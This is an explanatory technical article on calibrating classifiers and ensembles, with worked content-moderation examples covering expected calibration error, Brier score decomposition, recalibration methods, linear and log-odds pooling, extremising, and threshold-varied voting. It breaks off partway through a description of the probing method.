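# Calibration of classifier ensembles and thresholds under distribution shift

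## What are calibrated probabilities, and how are they measured?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or scans into those that show a tumour and those that do not. Most classifiers compute a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the evidence for a "yes", then answer yes if the score is above a threshold. A classifier is calibrated if users can read its scores as probabilities. This matters when people act on the score itself, as doctors, weather forecasters and moderators of online platforms do.

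A filter for harmful posts on a social network might give a post a score of 0.70 and flag it because the score is above a threshold of 0.50. The platform may run several such classifiers on every post and combine their outputs, which makes them members of an ensemble. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) point out in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* that calibrated scales make members easier to combine, because 0.70 from one then means the same as 0.70 from another.

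### Definition

Write Y = 1 for a harmful post and Y = 0 for a harmless one, and let p be the probability that the filter gives. The filter is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | p) = p

for every value of p that it produces. Of 1,000 posts at 0.70, about 700 should be harmful. If only 550 are, the filter is overconfident there: its probability lies too close to 1. If 850 are, it is underconfident. A single post settles nothing, since a harmless post at 0.70 is just what should happen three times in ten.

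Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 5% of all posts are harmful (a base rate of 0.05), a filter that gives every post a score of 0.05, regardless of content, is perfectly calibrated, because 5% of the posts with that score are harmful. But the filter is useless, because any threshold flags either every post or none. A useful filter has to give different posts different scores and still be calibrated at each score.

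### Reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error

To check calibration, an analyst groups posts with known labels into bins by score, then plots the share of harmful posts in each bin against the bin's average score in a reliability diagram. The points of a calibrated filter lie on the diagonal. An overconfident filter has a curve flatter than the diagonal, and an underconfident one has a steeper curve. The practice comes from meteorology. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920, in which rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) between 40% and 49%. The point for this bin is above the diagonal because the forecasts were too low.

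The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |share harmful in bin − mean score in bin|

Here are 20 posts, half of them harmful to keep the arithmetic easy, in four bins of equal width.

| Bin | Scores of the five posts | Mean score | Harmful posts | Share harmful | Gap |
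|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 | 0.10 | only the one at 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.30 | only the one at 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.70 | all but the one at 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 | 0.90 | all but the one at 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Each bin holds a quarter of the posts and has a gap of 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. If the bins are merged in pairs, the lower half has a mean score of 0.20 and 2 harmful posts in 10, and the upper half has a mean score of 0.80 and 8 harmful posts in 10. Both gaps are then 0, and so is the ECE. If every post has its own bin instead, the harmful post at 0.10 contributes a gap of 0.90, the harmless post at 0.11 contributes a gap of 0.11, and the average over all 20 posts gives an ECE of 0.32. The filter and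 the posts are the same in all three cases, so the differences in ECE come only from the choice of bins.

Wide bins can hide calibration error because scores that are too high cancel scores that are too low. If the bins are narrow, each holds so few cases that chance alone creates gaps between scores and outcomes, even for a perfectly calibrated classifier. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this effect by simulating a perfectly calibrated classifier a million times, with 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins. The true error was zero, but the ECE was systematically large. They found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of cases, and the best number of bins grew with the sample. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), that number grows as the cube root of the sample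 size and the bias shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bias takes about eight times as many labelled posts.

Better estimators help, up to a point. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a second classifier that learns the observed frequencies from the scores. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) sorts the cases by score and multiplies each case's error, Y − p, by its neighbour's. These products average zero for a calibrated classifier and above zero where the scores are consistently too low or too high, because neighbouring errors then tend to share a sign. The paper also shows that, without assumptions about the data, any estimator's average estimate of squared ECE can be wrong by c(1 − c)/2, where c is a score in the interior of the classifier's range. At c = 0.5 that is 0.125, however large the sample. This limit matters when the true frequency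 varies sharply between nearly equal scores, which is rare in practice. Still, an ECE published without its number of bins and cases is hard to interpret, and small differences between two ECEs on a few hundred cases are not meaningful.

Much of the literature instead computes ECE by comparing accuracy with confidence, the probability of whichever class the classifier picks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made this version popular. A post at 0.10 then counts as a "harmless" verdict with confidence 0.90. For the 20 posts, putting the confidences near 0.70 and those near 0.90 in separate bins gives an ECE of 0.10 again, but in general the two versions differ.

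### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean of (p − Y)², the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. A post scored 0.90 adds 0.01 to the sum if it is harmful and 0.81 if it is harmless. If each of the 20 posts has the mean score of its row in the table, the Brier score is 0.17.

Predicting the base rate for every case can produce a perfect ECE but not a perfect Brier score, because the expected Brier score is lowest when p is the true probability of each case. Giving all 20 posts the base rate of 0.50 produces an ECE of 0 but a Brier score of 0.25, which is worse than the filter's 0.17.

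The number mixes several kinds of error. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, proves a decomposition that separates them. Let r be the share of harmful posts among all those with the same score, and q the true probability that this particular post is harmful, given everything the filter could have read in it. Then, with E for the average over posts,

Brier score = E[q(1 − q)] + E[(q − r)²] + E[(r − p)²]

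The three terms are the refinement loss, the grouping loss and the calibration loss. (Terminology varies: some authors call the first term irreducible loss and use "refinement loss" for the first two together.)

Grouping loss arises when posts with the same score have different true probabilities. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give the example of a calibrated model that assigns a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer. In the group as a whole, 60% have cancer, but one subgroup consists entirely of cancer patients while only 20% of another have the disease. The 60% estimate is therefore correct on average but wrong for every patient. They found grouping loss in pre-trained networks for images and for text. Reliability diagrams cannot reveal it because they show only averages at each score.

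Suppose the filter's 20 posts represent a large population with the same frequencies, and half the posts at every score come from a gaming forum where violent phrases are mostly banter. Among posts scored near 0.70 or 0.90, 80% are harmful overall, but the true probability of harm is 0.60 on the forum and 1.00 elsewhere. Among posts scored near 0.10 or 0.30, 20% are harmful overall, but the true probability is 0 on the forum and 0.40 elsewhere. The Brier score of 0.17 then splits as follows.

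- Calibration loss is 0.01, the square of the gap of 0.10 in each bin. Adjusting the scores after training can remove it.
- Grouping loss is 0.04, since each true probability lies 0.20 from the average at its score. Removing it takes a filter that distinguishes the forum from other places.
- Refinement loss is 0.12. Some posts are ambiguous even to a filter that makes perfect use of their content, and only new information, such as the conversation around the post, could reduce this part.

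The decomposition also shows what is wrong with the filter that gives every post the base rate. Its loss of 0.25 consists of the same refinement loss of 0.12, no calibration loss, and a grouping loss of 0.13, which accounts for all of its uselessness.

### Recalibration

Recalibration leaves the classifier unchanged and fits a function that maps its scores to observed frequencies. The function is fitted on calibration data, which are labelled cases not used in training. Most recalibration uses one of three methods.

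Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older type of classifier, fits a logistic curve. In a neural network it starts from the logit z, the raw output before conversion to a probability. A score p corresponds to z = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The recalibrated probability is

1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

and a computer searches for the a and b that minimise the log-loss on the calibration data, that is, the average of −ln(probability given to what actually happened). A value of a below 1 pulls probabilities towards the middle, and b shifts them all up or down. With a = 0.5 and b = −ln 2, a score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1; the square root makes them 3 to 1, the shift halves them to 1.5 to 1, and the result is 0.60. Platt also softened the labels to guard against overfitting: with ten harmful and ten harmless posts, the targets become 11/12 and 1/12 in place of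 1 and 0.

Platt scaling's logistic shape is exactly right if the raw outputs are normally distributed within each class, with the same variance in both. Silva Filho and colleagues show that it can fail on an overconfident classifier when fitted directly to probabilities, because an S-shaped curve over the range from 0 to 1 pushes scores towards the extremes. Converting the probabilities to logits first avoids this.

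Temperature scaling is simpler still, dividing the logits by a single fitted number T, the temperature. For a yes-or-no classifier, this is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. At T = 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75, a score of 0.10 becomes 0.25, and a score of 0.50 does not change. With many classes, the same T divides every logit. This keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy does not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. They trace the idea to a calibration test that the statistician David Cox devised in 1958.

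Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so it can correct only a uniform excess or lack of confidence. The errors in the 20 posts are not uniform. With the row means as scores, the best temperature is about 1.25, which moves 0.90 down to 0.85 but also moves 0.70 down to 0.66, although the observed share for both is 0.80. The ECE barely falls, from 0.10 to 0.095. Platt scaling does no better here, because the sample is symmetrical and the best b is zero.

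Isotonic regression gives up the formula and fits a staircase, assuming only that a higher score never means a lower probability. The procedure is as follows:

1. Sort the cases by score and take each label, 0 or 1, as a first estimate.
2. Wherever an estimate exceeds the one after it, merge the two and give both their average.
3. Repeat, weighting merged groups by size, until the estimates never fall.

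Applying this to the 20 individual posts produces six steps, at 0, 0.20, 0.33, 0.67, 0.80 and 1. Although the lowest and highest steps are each based on two posts, the recalibrated filter would treat any post scoring below 0.09 as certainly harmless. Practitioners often clip such values slightly away from 0 and 1. The flat steps also add grouping loss, because posts that used to have different scores now share one.

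The amount of calibration data needed depends on the method. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019), methods that fit a curve of a fixed shape need, in theory, on the order of 1/ε² cases to reach a calibration error of ε, provided that some curve of that shape fits that well. Replacing the scores in each of B bins with the observed frequency takes B times as many. For an error of 0.05, ignoring constant factors, that means hundreds of cases for curve fitting and thousands for binning with ten bins. Isotonic regression also needs more data than a one-parameter fit because it estimates a level for each step.

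Experiments mostly support this. With 5,000 calibration images from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% with temperature scaling and to 5.0% with isotonic regression. A method with about 10,000 parameters raised it to 25.5%. On a two-class set of film reviews with only 872 calibration cases, however, isotonic regression cut the ECE from 6.6% to 1.7%, and temperature scaling cut it to 1.8%. *BAS* (2026) reports that isotonic regression on language models' stated confidence achieved most of its gains with fairly small samples. Those models began with ECEs of 60% to 90%, so even a crude correction reduced the error a lot.

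Temperature scaling can fail, particularly with a small sample, if the classifier makes no mistakes on the calibration data. The log-loss then keeps falling as T approaches zero, which drives every score to 0 or 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, which is sensible for an overconfident network but blocks the correction an underconfident one needs. The networks of 2017 were mostly overconfident, but *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds newer image networks systematically underconfident on familiar kinds of data, so the direction of the error needs to be measured.

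### The cost-optimal threshold

A probability does not yet decide whether to flag a post. That depends on what the mistakes cost. Let F be the cost of a false positive, flagging a harmless post, and M the cost of a false negative, missing a harmful one; correct decisions cost nothing. If a post is harmful with probability p, flagging it costs (1 − p)F on average and leaving it costs pM. Flagging is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M). The best threshold is therefore

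t = F / (F + M)

The threshold t is 0.50 if missing a harmful post is as bad as flagging a harmless one, and 0.25 if it is three times as bad.

The derivation treats p as the true frequency of harm, which is correct only if the filter is calibrated. At t = 0.25, the filter flags the posts near 0.30, of which only 20% are harmful. With F = 1 and M = 3, the expected loss is 0.80 for flagging such a post and 0.60 for leaving it, so miscalibration adds 0.20 per post. The posts near 0.10 are just as miscalibrated, but this adds no loss because 0.10 and the true 0.20 are both below the threshold. At t = 0.50, no post is on the wrong side of the threshold, so an ECE of 0.10 adds no loss.

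This explains why ECE is a poor guide to whether recalibration will help. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) tested six pre-trained models on 14 hate-speech datasets, at 11 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99. ECE correlated very poorly with the benefit of recalibration. Their own measure, which counts only the miscalibration that puts cases on the wrong side of the threshold, correlated closely with that benefit (r² = 0.88 for isotonic regression).

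They also prove that moving the threshold can replace recalibration, as long as the observed frequency never falls as the score rises. The platform could keep the raw scores and set the threshold at 0.50, between the posts with a 20% frequency of harm and those with 80%. This doesn't reduce the labelling needed, since finding the right threshold requires knowing the same frequencies. It also ties the threshold to one pair of costs. If the platform revises M, it has to look for a new threshold, whereas with calibrated probabilities it only has to compute a new t from the formula.

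Neither remedy reduces the grouping loss, which can be the larger problem near the threshold. After perfect recalibration, all posts near 0.10 and 0.30 get 0.20 and stay up. But those from outside the gaming forum are harmful with probability 0.40, so leaving them up has an expected loss of 1.20 each, compared with 0.60 for flagging them. Averaged over both sources, the avoidable loss is 0.30 per post, more than the 0.20 that miscalibration added for the posts near 0.30. In the hate-speech experiments, Perez-Lebel and colleagues also found that further training of the model improved on isotonic regression, while more elaborate recalibration methods did not.

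The fitted curve, the temperature and any hand-picked threshold all come from the calibration data, so they hold only for posts like the ones in that data. Distribution shift is any difference between the calibration data and the data the classifier is used on, whether in the base rate, the mix of posts or what counts as harmful.

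## Why is an average of calibrated classifiers not calibrated?

The simplest way to combine classifiers is a linear pool, a weighted average of their probabilities. A linear pool of calibrated classifiers is never calibrated unless the classifiers always agree.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give a small example. Two filters score every post either 0.25 or 0.75, and the four possible pairs of scores are equally common. For 400 posts, the frequencies are:

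| Filter A | Filter B | Average | Posts | Harmful posts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

Filter A gives 0.75 to 200 posts, of which 150 are harmful, and 0.25 to the other 200, of which 50 are harmful. It is calibrated, and so is filter B. But all the posts with an average score of 0.75 are harmful, and none of those with an average of 0.25 are, so the average is not calibrated. The posts that filter A scores 0.75 include some that filter B scores high and some that it scores low. When both scores are high, the right probability is higher than either of them, but an average can never exceed the larger of its inputs.

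### The theorem and its proof

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves in Theorem 2.1 that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and underconfident if at least two of the forecasts sometimes differ. The forecasts p₁, …, pₖ are for the same yes-or-no event, and the pool is their weighted average p = Σ wᵢpᵢ, with positive weights that sum to 1.

The proof that it is uncalibrated takes four steps:

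1. Among cases with the score pᵢ, the outcome Y averages pᵢ, because member i is calibrated. Therefore E[pᵢY] = E[pᵢ²].
2. Taking the weighted sum over members gives E[pY] = Σ wᵢE[pᵢ²].
3. If the pool were calibrated too, the reasoning of step 1 would give E[pY] = E[p²].
4. But the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares unless all the numbers are equal. So E[p²] is smaller than Σ wᵢE[pᵢ²] whenever members differ, and the pool cannot be calibrated.

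In the example, E[p²] is 0.281 and E[pY] is 0.313.

The difference between these two quantities also gives the direction of the error. It equals D = E[Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)²], the average disagreement among the members. Let V be the variance of the pool's probability from case to case. The pool's mean is correct, since it equals the base rate just as each member's mean does, so the covariance of p and Y is V + D. The straight line that best fits the outcomes to the pool's probabilities then has the slope

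1 + D/V

A calibrated classifier has a slope of 1. An average of calibrated members has a slope above 1, so its reliability curve is, on the whole, steeper than the diagonal. In the example, D and V are both 0.031, so the slope is 2, and the share of harmful posts rises from 0 to 1 as the average rises from 0.25 to 0.75. If the members are calibrated, a platform can estimate how underconfident its average is from unlabelled posts, because D and V depend only on the scores.

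### Two forecasters with separate evidence

Ranjan and Gneiting illustrate the theorem with a simulation in which the best possible combination is known. For each case, the simulation draws two independent pieces of evidence, a₁ and a₂, from normal distributions with mean 0 and variances 1 and 2. The event happens with probability Φ(a₁ + a₂), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Equivalently, it happens if a₁ + a₂ plus some standard normal noise is above zero.

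One forecaster sees only a₁. The unseen part, a₂ plus the noise, has variance 2 + 1 = 3, so the calibrated forecast is p₁ = Φ(a₁/√3). The other sees only a₂ and faces an unseen variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so p₂ = Φ(a₂/√2). Anyone who knows both forecasts can work backwards to a₁ and a₂, and the best combination is

Φ(√3 Φ⁻¹(p₁) + √2 Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Suppose both forecasters give a probability of 0.80. Since Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84, the evidence must have been a₁ = 1.46 and a₂ = 1.19. These sum to 2.65, so the true probability is about 0.996, but the average forecast is still 0.80. Each forecast was below 0.996 mainly because the forecaster lacked the other's evidence.

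The figure of 0.996 is conditional on both forecasts. Calibration of the pool is a weaker requirement because it conditions only on their average, and cases with an average of 0.80 also include pairs such as 0.70 and 0.90. With equal weights, about 99.7% of all cases with that average are positive, so the pool is badly underconfident there whether we condition on both forecasts or only on their average.

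When the two forecasts average 0.50, the average is calibrated but can differ from the true probability given both forecasts. If p₁ is 0.80 and p₂ is 0.20, the true probability is 0.61, and if the forecasts are swapped, it is 0.39. Both pairs are equally common, so half of these cases are positive, which matches the average. The remaining error is grouping loss, which arises because the average doesn't show which forecaster gave which forecast.

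### Correcting the average

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the average x through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution:

H(x) = ∫₀ˣ tᵅ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵝ⁻¹ dt ÷ ∫₀¹ tᵅ⁻¹(1 − t)ᵝ⁻¹ dt

The weights, α and β are fitted to labelled data. Setting α = β = 1 leaves the average unchanged, while larger equal values push it away from 0.50 along an S-shaped curve. In the simulation, the fitted α was 9.55, and β should be about the same because the set-up treats yes and no alike. With both at 9.55, an average of 0.60 becomes 0.81, 0.70 becomes 0.96 and 0.80 becomes 0.998.

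A common alternative is to average the log-odds of the N members and multiply the result by a number a:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a × (1/N) Σ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

With a = 1, this is the geometric mean of the odds. Using a > 1 is called extremising. For example, two forecasts of 0.80 each have odds of 4 to 1. Combining them with a = 1 gives 0.80, while a = 2 gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why both parts of the formula help. The first reason is that the probability scale is compressed near its ends, so random errors there pull an average towards the middle. If the right answer is 0.95 and two forecasters err by equal amounts of log-odds in opposite directions, they might say 0.99 and 0.81. Their average is 0.90, but averaging the log-odds restores 0.95. The second reason,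 which applies in the simulation, is that each forecaster allows for missing information that the group as a whole may have. Only extremising corrects for this, because averaging log-odds has no effect on it.

The multiplier a has to be estimated from data. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested this one-parameter method on forecasts by more than 1,300 experts. According to *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post that reviews the paper, the method had a lower Brier score than the mean, the median and the beta-transformed pool, and the best values of a ranged from 1.16 to 3.92. That range is so wide that a multiplier estimated from one group of forecasters is a poor guide for another.

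One can also treat the average as the score of a single classifier and apply any standard recalibration method to it. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) uses temperature scaling, fitting a temperature to each member and then a second one to the average. On data like the calibration data, the second temperature was below 1, which sharpens the average, as one would expect from the theorem. On an external corpus it was above 1 because the ensemble was overconfident.

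With few labels, a flexible recalibration map can add more error than it removes. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado averaged a logistic regression and a random forest on a small set of German credit records, then recalibrated the average with a non-decreasing curve. This raised the log-loss on the test data from 0.52 to 0.75. The Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes less, rose only from 0.17 to 0.18.

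For a platform with few harmful posts there is a further trap. The linear pool's probabilities are too close to the base rate, which may be far from 0.50. Suppose 5% of posts are harmful and two calibrated filters, one reading the text and one examining the image, both give a post 0.20. If their evidence is independent among harmful posts and also among harmless ones, a formula in *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the exact answer. With o₁ and o₂ for the two filters' odds and π for the base rate,

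combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π

Here the combined odds are 0.25 × 0.25 × 19 = 1.19, so two filters that each raise the probability from 0.05 to 0.20 together raise it to 0.54. Extremising the average of 0.20 with a = 2 would instead lower it to 0.06, because 0.20 is below 0.50. At the earlier threshold of 0.25 (F = 1, M = 3), both the plain average and the extremised one would leave the post up, at an expected loss of 1.63, compared with 0.46 for flagging it.

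The remedy is to estimate from the data which probability the correction should leave unchanged. Taking logarithms turns Tammet and colleagues' formula into Platt scaling of the average log-odds, with a = 2 and b = ln 19. A beta transform with unequal α and β can also move the unchanged point. Temperature scaling cannot, since it always leaves 0.50 unchanged.

A test of accuracy can miss these differences. Tammet and colleagues prove that for two members, averaging the probabilities, averaging the log-odds and multiplying the odds all give a result above 0.50 exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 1. Only thresholds other than 0.50, or a measure such as the Brier score, show which rule is better.

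### When the members are overconfident

The theorem assumes calibrated members. If the members are overconfident, the same pull towards the base rate can improve calibration. In the 400-post example, suppose both filters give 0 and 1 in place of 0.25 and 0.75. Each is now overconfident, since its scores imply certainty but it is right only 75% of the time. The averages are 0, 0.50 and 1, which match the actual shares of harmful posts, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated even though neither filter is.

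If every member has the right mean and a slope of s, the pool's slope is s(1 + D/V). The altered filters have s = 0.5, and their disagreement doubles the slope to exactly 1. Averaging can correct overconfidence fully, too little or too much, depending on how much the members disagree. If the members are already underconfident, like the newer image networks in *Beyond Overconfidence*, averaging makes the underconfidence worse.

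In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) prove a broader version for forecasts of any numerical quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. Linear pooling tends to spread out the combined forecast. They think this partly explains why the linear pool has been so successful in practice, where individual forecasts are often too narrow.

Tammet and colleagues measured the effect in simulations of two members with separate evidence. When the members were calibrated, using the plain average instead of the best rule raised log-loss by 0.089 bits per case, about a fifth of the best rule's improvement over always answering 0.50. When each member reported twice the log-odds that its evidence justified, the increase fell to 0.015 bits. The best rule is then to average the log-odds without extremising. For example, two members whose evidence justifies 0.80 each both report 0.94,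 which is also the correct combined probability.

Averaging gives the correct probability when each member is calibrated for a different situation and only one of those situations applies. Suppose a slang word is a threat in one dialect and a joke in another. The platform has a separate calibrated filter for each dialect but does not know which dialect a post is in. If the filters give 0.80 and 0.30 and the dialects are equally likely, the probability of harm is the average, 0.55. This does not contradict the theorem, because neither filter is calibrated on posts from both dialects together. In Tammet and colleagues' simulation of such a case, multiplying the odds did worse than always predicting 0.50.

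### Shared and separate evidence

How far to extremise depends on how much the members' evidence overlaps. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) uses the example of a basket that holds one fair coin and one coin with two heads. Someone flips a coin picked at random from the basket, and it lands heads. The probability that it is the two-headed coin is then 2/3. If two forecasters saw the same flip, both say 2/3, and the combined probability is also 2/3. If they saw different flips of that coin, both heads, each still says 2/3, but the combined probability is 4/5. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so they don't determine whether the right multiplier for the log-odds is 1 or 2.

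For intermediate cases they model the evidence as a pool of many small pieces, with a base rate of 0.50. Each of N forecasters uses a fraction δ of the pool, any two of them share a fraction λ of what they use, and the group as a whole uses a fraction δ′. The model works with Φ⁻¹(p) in place of log-odds. The multiplier that would make the average match a forecast from all the group's evidence varies from case to case, around a central value of

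N/(1 + (N − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ)/(1 − δ′))

For two forecasters who each use 30% of the evidence, this gives:

| Overlap λ | Evidence used by the pair, δ′ | Central multiplier | Two forecasts of 0.80 become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all shared) | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 0 (none shared) | 0.60 | 2.65 | 0.99 |

The multiplier grows with the number of forecasters and how much each one knows, and shrinks as their information overlaps more. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of a close team needs little extremising, but the average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot. Classifiers trained on the same posts are more like the close team, while a text filter and a filter that examines the account's history are more like separate sources.

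A single multiplier is only an approximation when evidence is partly shared. In one of Tammet and colleagues' simulations, two members each had one private observation and one shared observation. The best multiplier for the average log-odds was 1.2, compared with 2 for fully separate evidence, and even with that multiplier the result was 0.044 bits per case worse than the ideal. The right correction varies from case to case, depending on whether the shared or the private observation produced the score.

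Even the direction of the correction can be wrong for particular scores. Another construction by Satopää and colleagues shows this with two calibrated forecasters whose forecasts are statistically independent. For example, two filters might each score posts 0.40 or 0.60, with all four pairs of scores equally common. In one case, the share of harmful posts is 1.00 where both scores are 0.60, 0.20 where they differ, and 0.60 where both are 0.40. In another, the shares are 0.40, 0.80 and 0, respectively. Both filters are calibrated and the slope of the average is 2 in each case, yet posts that both filters score 0.60 are all harmful in the first case and mostly harmless in the second. Such extreme patterns are unlikely in practice, but they show that neither unlabelled scores nor separate calibration checks on each member are enough to determine how to combine the members' scores. That requires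 labelled posts that all the members have scored.

Assuming too much independence leads to the opposite error, overconfidence. In *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026) studied methods for combining labels, using 39 datasets labelled by many people as well as labels from groups of language models. Simple majority voting was underconfident. Methods that fit a statistical model of the labellers were overconfident, although the Bayesian version is provably perfectly calibrated if its model is true. Such models commonly assume that labellers make mistakes independently, so shared mistakes are a likely reason for the overconfidence.

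### Ensembles of neural networks

Practitioners often train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the outputs. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) examines the calibration of such networks when they choose among many classes, comparing accuracy with confidence in the chosen class.

Their argument differs from Ranjan and Gneiting's. Suppose three networks classify a photograph. Two pick "cat", with confidences of 0.70 and 0.60. The third picks "dog" with a confidence of 0.60 and gives "cat" a probability of 0.30. The ensemble picks "cat" with a confidence of (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.30)/3 = 0.53, while the members' average confidence is 0.63. The ensemble's confidence can never exceed the members' average, because each member gives its own pick at least as much probability as it gives the ensemble's pick.

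Now suppose that each member's mean confidence over the test set equals its accuracy, and that the same is true of the ensemble. Then the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its members are on average. But ensembles usually are more accurate, which is why people build them. So if the members are calibrated and the ensemble is more accurate than their average, the ensemble must be underconfident. This result covers only mean confidence over a whole test set, and Wu and Gales leave open what holds at each level of confidence.

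Their experiments on CIFAR-100 are consistent with this. They trained an early convolutional network called LeNet and three modern designs on 45,000 images, used 5,000 more to fit temperatures, and tested on 10,000. When they set the members to their best temperatures and averaged the outputs, the ensembles' reliability curves lay above the diagonal, which indicates underconfidence. The best temperature for an ensemble was consistently lower than for its members.

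The calibration error varied by network. For LeNet, the plain average had an ECE of 11.6%. Fitting temperatures to the members reduced this to 3.2%, and fitting one temperature to the average reduced it to 2.2%. For the modern networks, these two methods gave similar results. (Fitting after averaging also leaves the ensemble's chosen class unchanged, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes.) One of the modern networks, DenseNet-121, had an ensemble ECE of 1.6% without recalibration, and fitting a temperature to the average did not change it. Its members needed a higher temperature than the ensemble did, so they were probably overconfident by about as much as averaging happened to correct.

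## How can varied thresholds turn yes-or-no votes into a probability?

Many ensembles combine votes instead of probabilities. Each member compares its score with a threshold and votes yes or no. The ensemble's score is the vote share, the fraction of members that vote yes. Whether that share can serve as a probability depends largely on where the thresholds lie.

Suppose ten filters all estimate the probability of harm perfectly and use a threshold of 0.50. Posts with true probabilities of 0.51 and 0.70 both get ten yes votes, while a post at 0.49 gets none. The vote share can only be 0 or 1, so the ensemble is badly overconfident even though every filter's own estimate is correct.

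The same ten filters now have the thresholds 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on up to 0.95. The post at 0.70 passes the seven thresholds from 0.05 to 0.65 and fails the other three, so its vote share is 0.70. The posts at 0.51 and 0.49 get five votes each.

### Where to put the thresholds

The example is a case of a general rule. Let s be a score that all the members share, and let each member draw its threshold T at random from a distribution with cumulative distribution function F. (F is a distribution here, not the cost of a false positive.) A member says yes if T is below s, which happens with probability F(s). Therefore

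expected vote share = P(T < s) = F(s)

If every threshold is 0.50, F jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(s) = s and the vote share equals the score, so the vote share is calibrated only if the score already was.

An uncalibrated score needs a different threshold distribution F. If F equals the score's recalibration map g, the expected vote share is g(s), which is calibrated. It is better to place K thresholds at the scores where g reaches 0.5/K, 1.5/K, 2.5/K and so on than to draw them at random, because the vote share is then g(s) rounded to the nearest 1/K. With ten random thresholds, a post that should get 0.70 gets a vote share with a standard deviation of 0.14.

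If a filter needs temperature scaling with T = 2, the thresholds for ten members are about 0.003, 0.03, 0.10, 0.22, 0.40, 0.60, 0.78, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.997. A post with a score of 0.80 passes seven of them, and its recalibrated probability is 0.67. A post with a score of 0.95 passes eight, and its recalibrated probability is 0.81. The thresholds cluster near 0 and 1 because an overconfident filter produces too many scores there.

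A distribution function rises from 0 to 1 and never falls, so the method needs a recalibration map that never falls. The map may start above 0 or stop short of 1, but then some members have to vote the same way on every post. Among the 20 posts used earlier to illustrate calibration, 20% of those with scores up to 0.32 were harmful, as were 80% of those with scores of 0.68 or higher. Ten members can reproduce these frequencies if two always vote yes, two always vote no, and six have a threshold of 0.50. The four constant votes provide no information about any post, but they keep the share of yes votes from reaching 0 or 1.

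Varying the thresholds adds no information, because all the votes come from the same score. Two posts with equal scores always get equal vote shares, and grouping loss stays at least as high as before. Anyone who can see s can compute g(s) directly, without rounding. If g is exact, rounding adds at most 1/(4K²) to the Brier score, or 0.0025 with ten members. Varying the thresholds on one score is therefore just a form of recalibration. The method becomes more interesting when the members return only a yes or a no, or when each member learns something different.

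### Probing

Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Estimating Class Membership Probabilities using Classifier Learners*, proposed a method called probing, which trains a separate classifier for each threshold. It works as follows:

1. Choose a set of values of t between 0 and 1, such as 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95.
2. For each t, train a classifier to minimise its total cost when a false negative costs 1 − t and a false positive costs t.
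3. Run all the classifiers on a new post and average their decisions.

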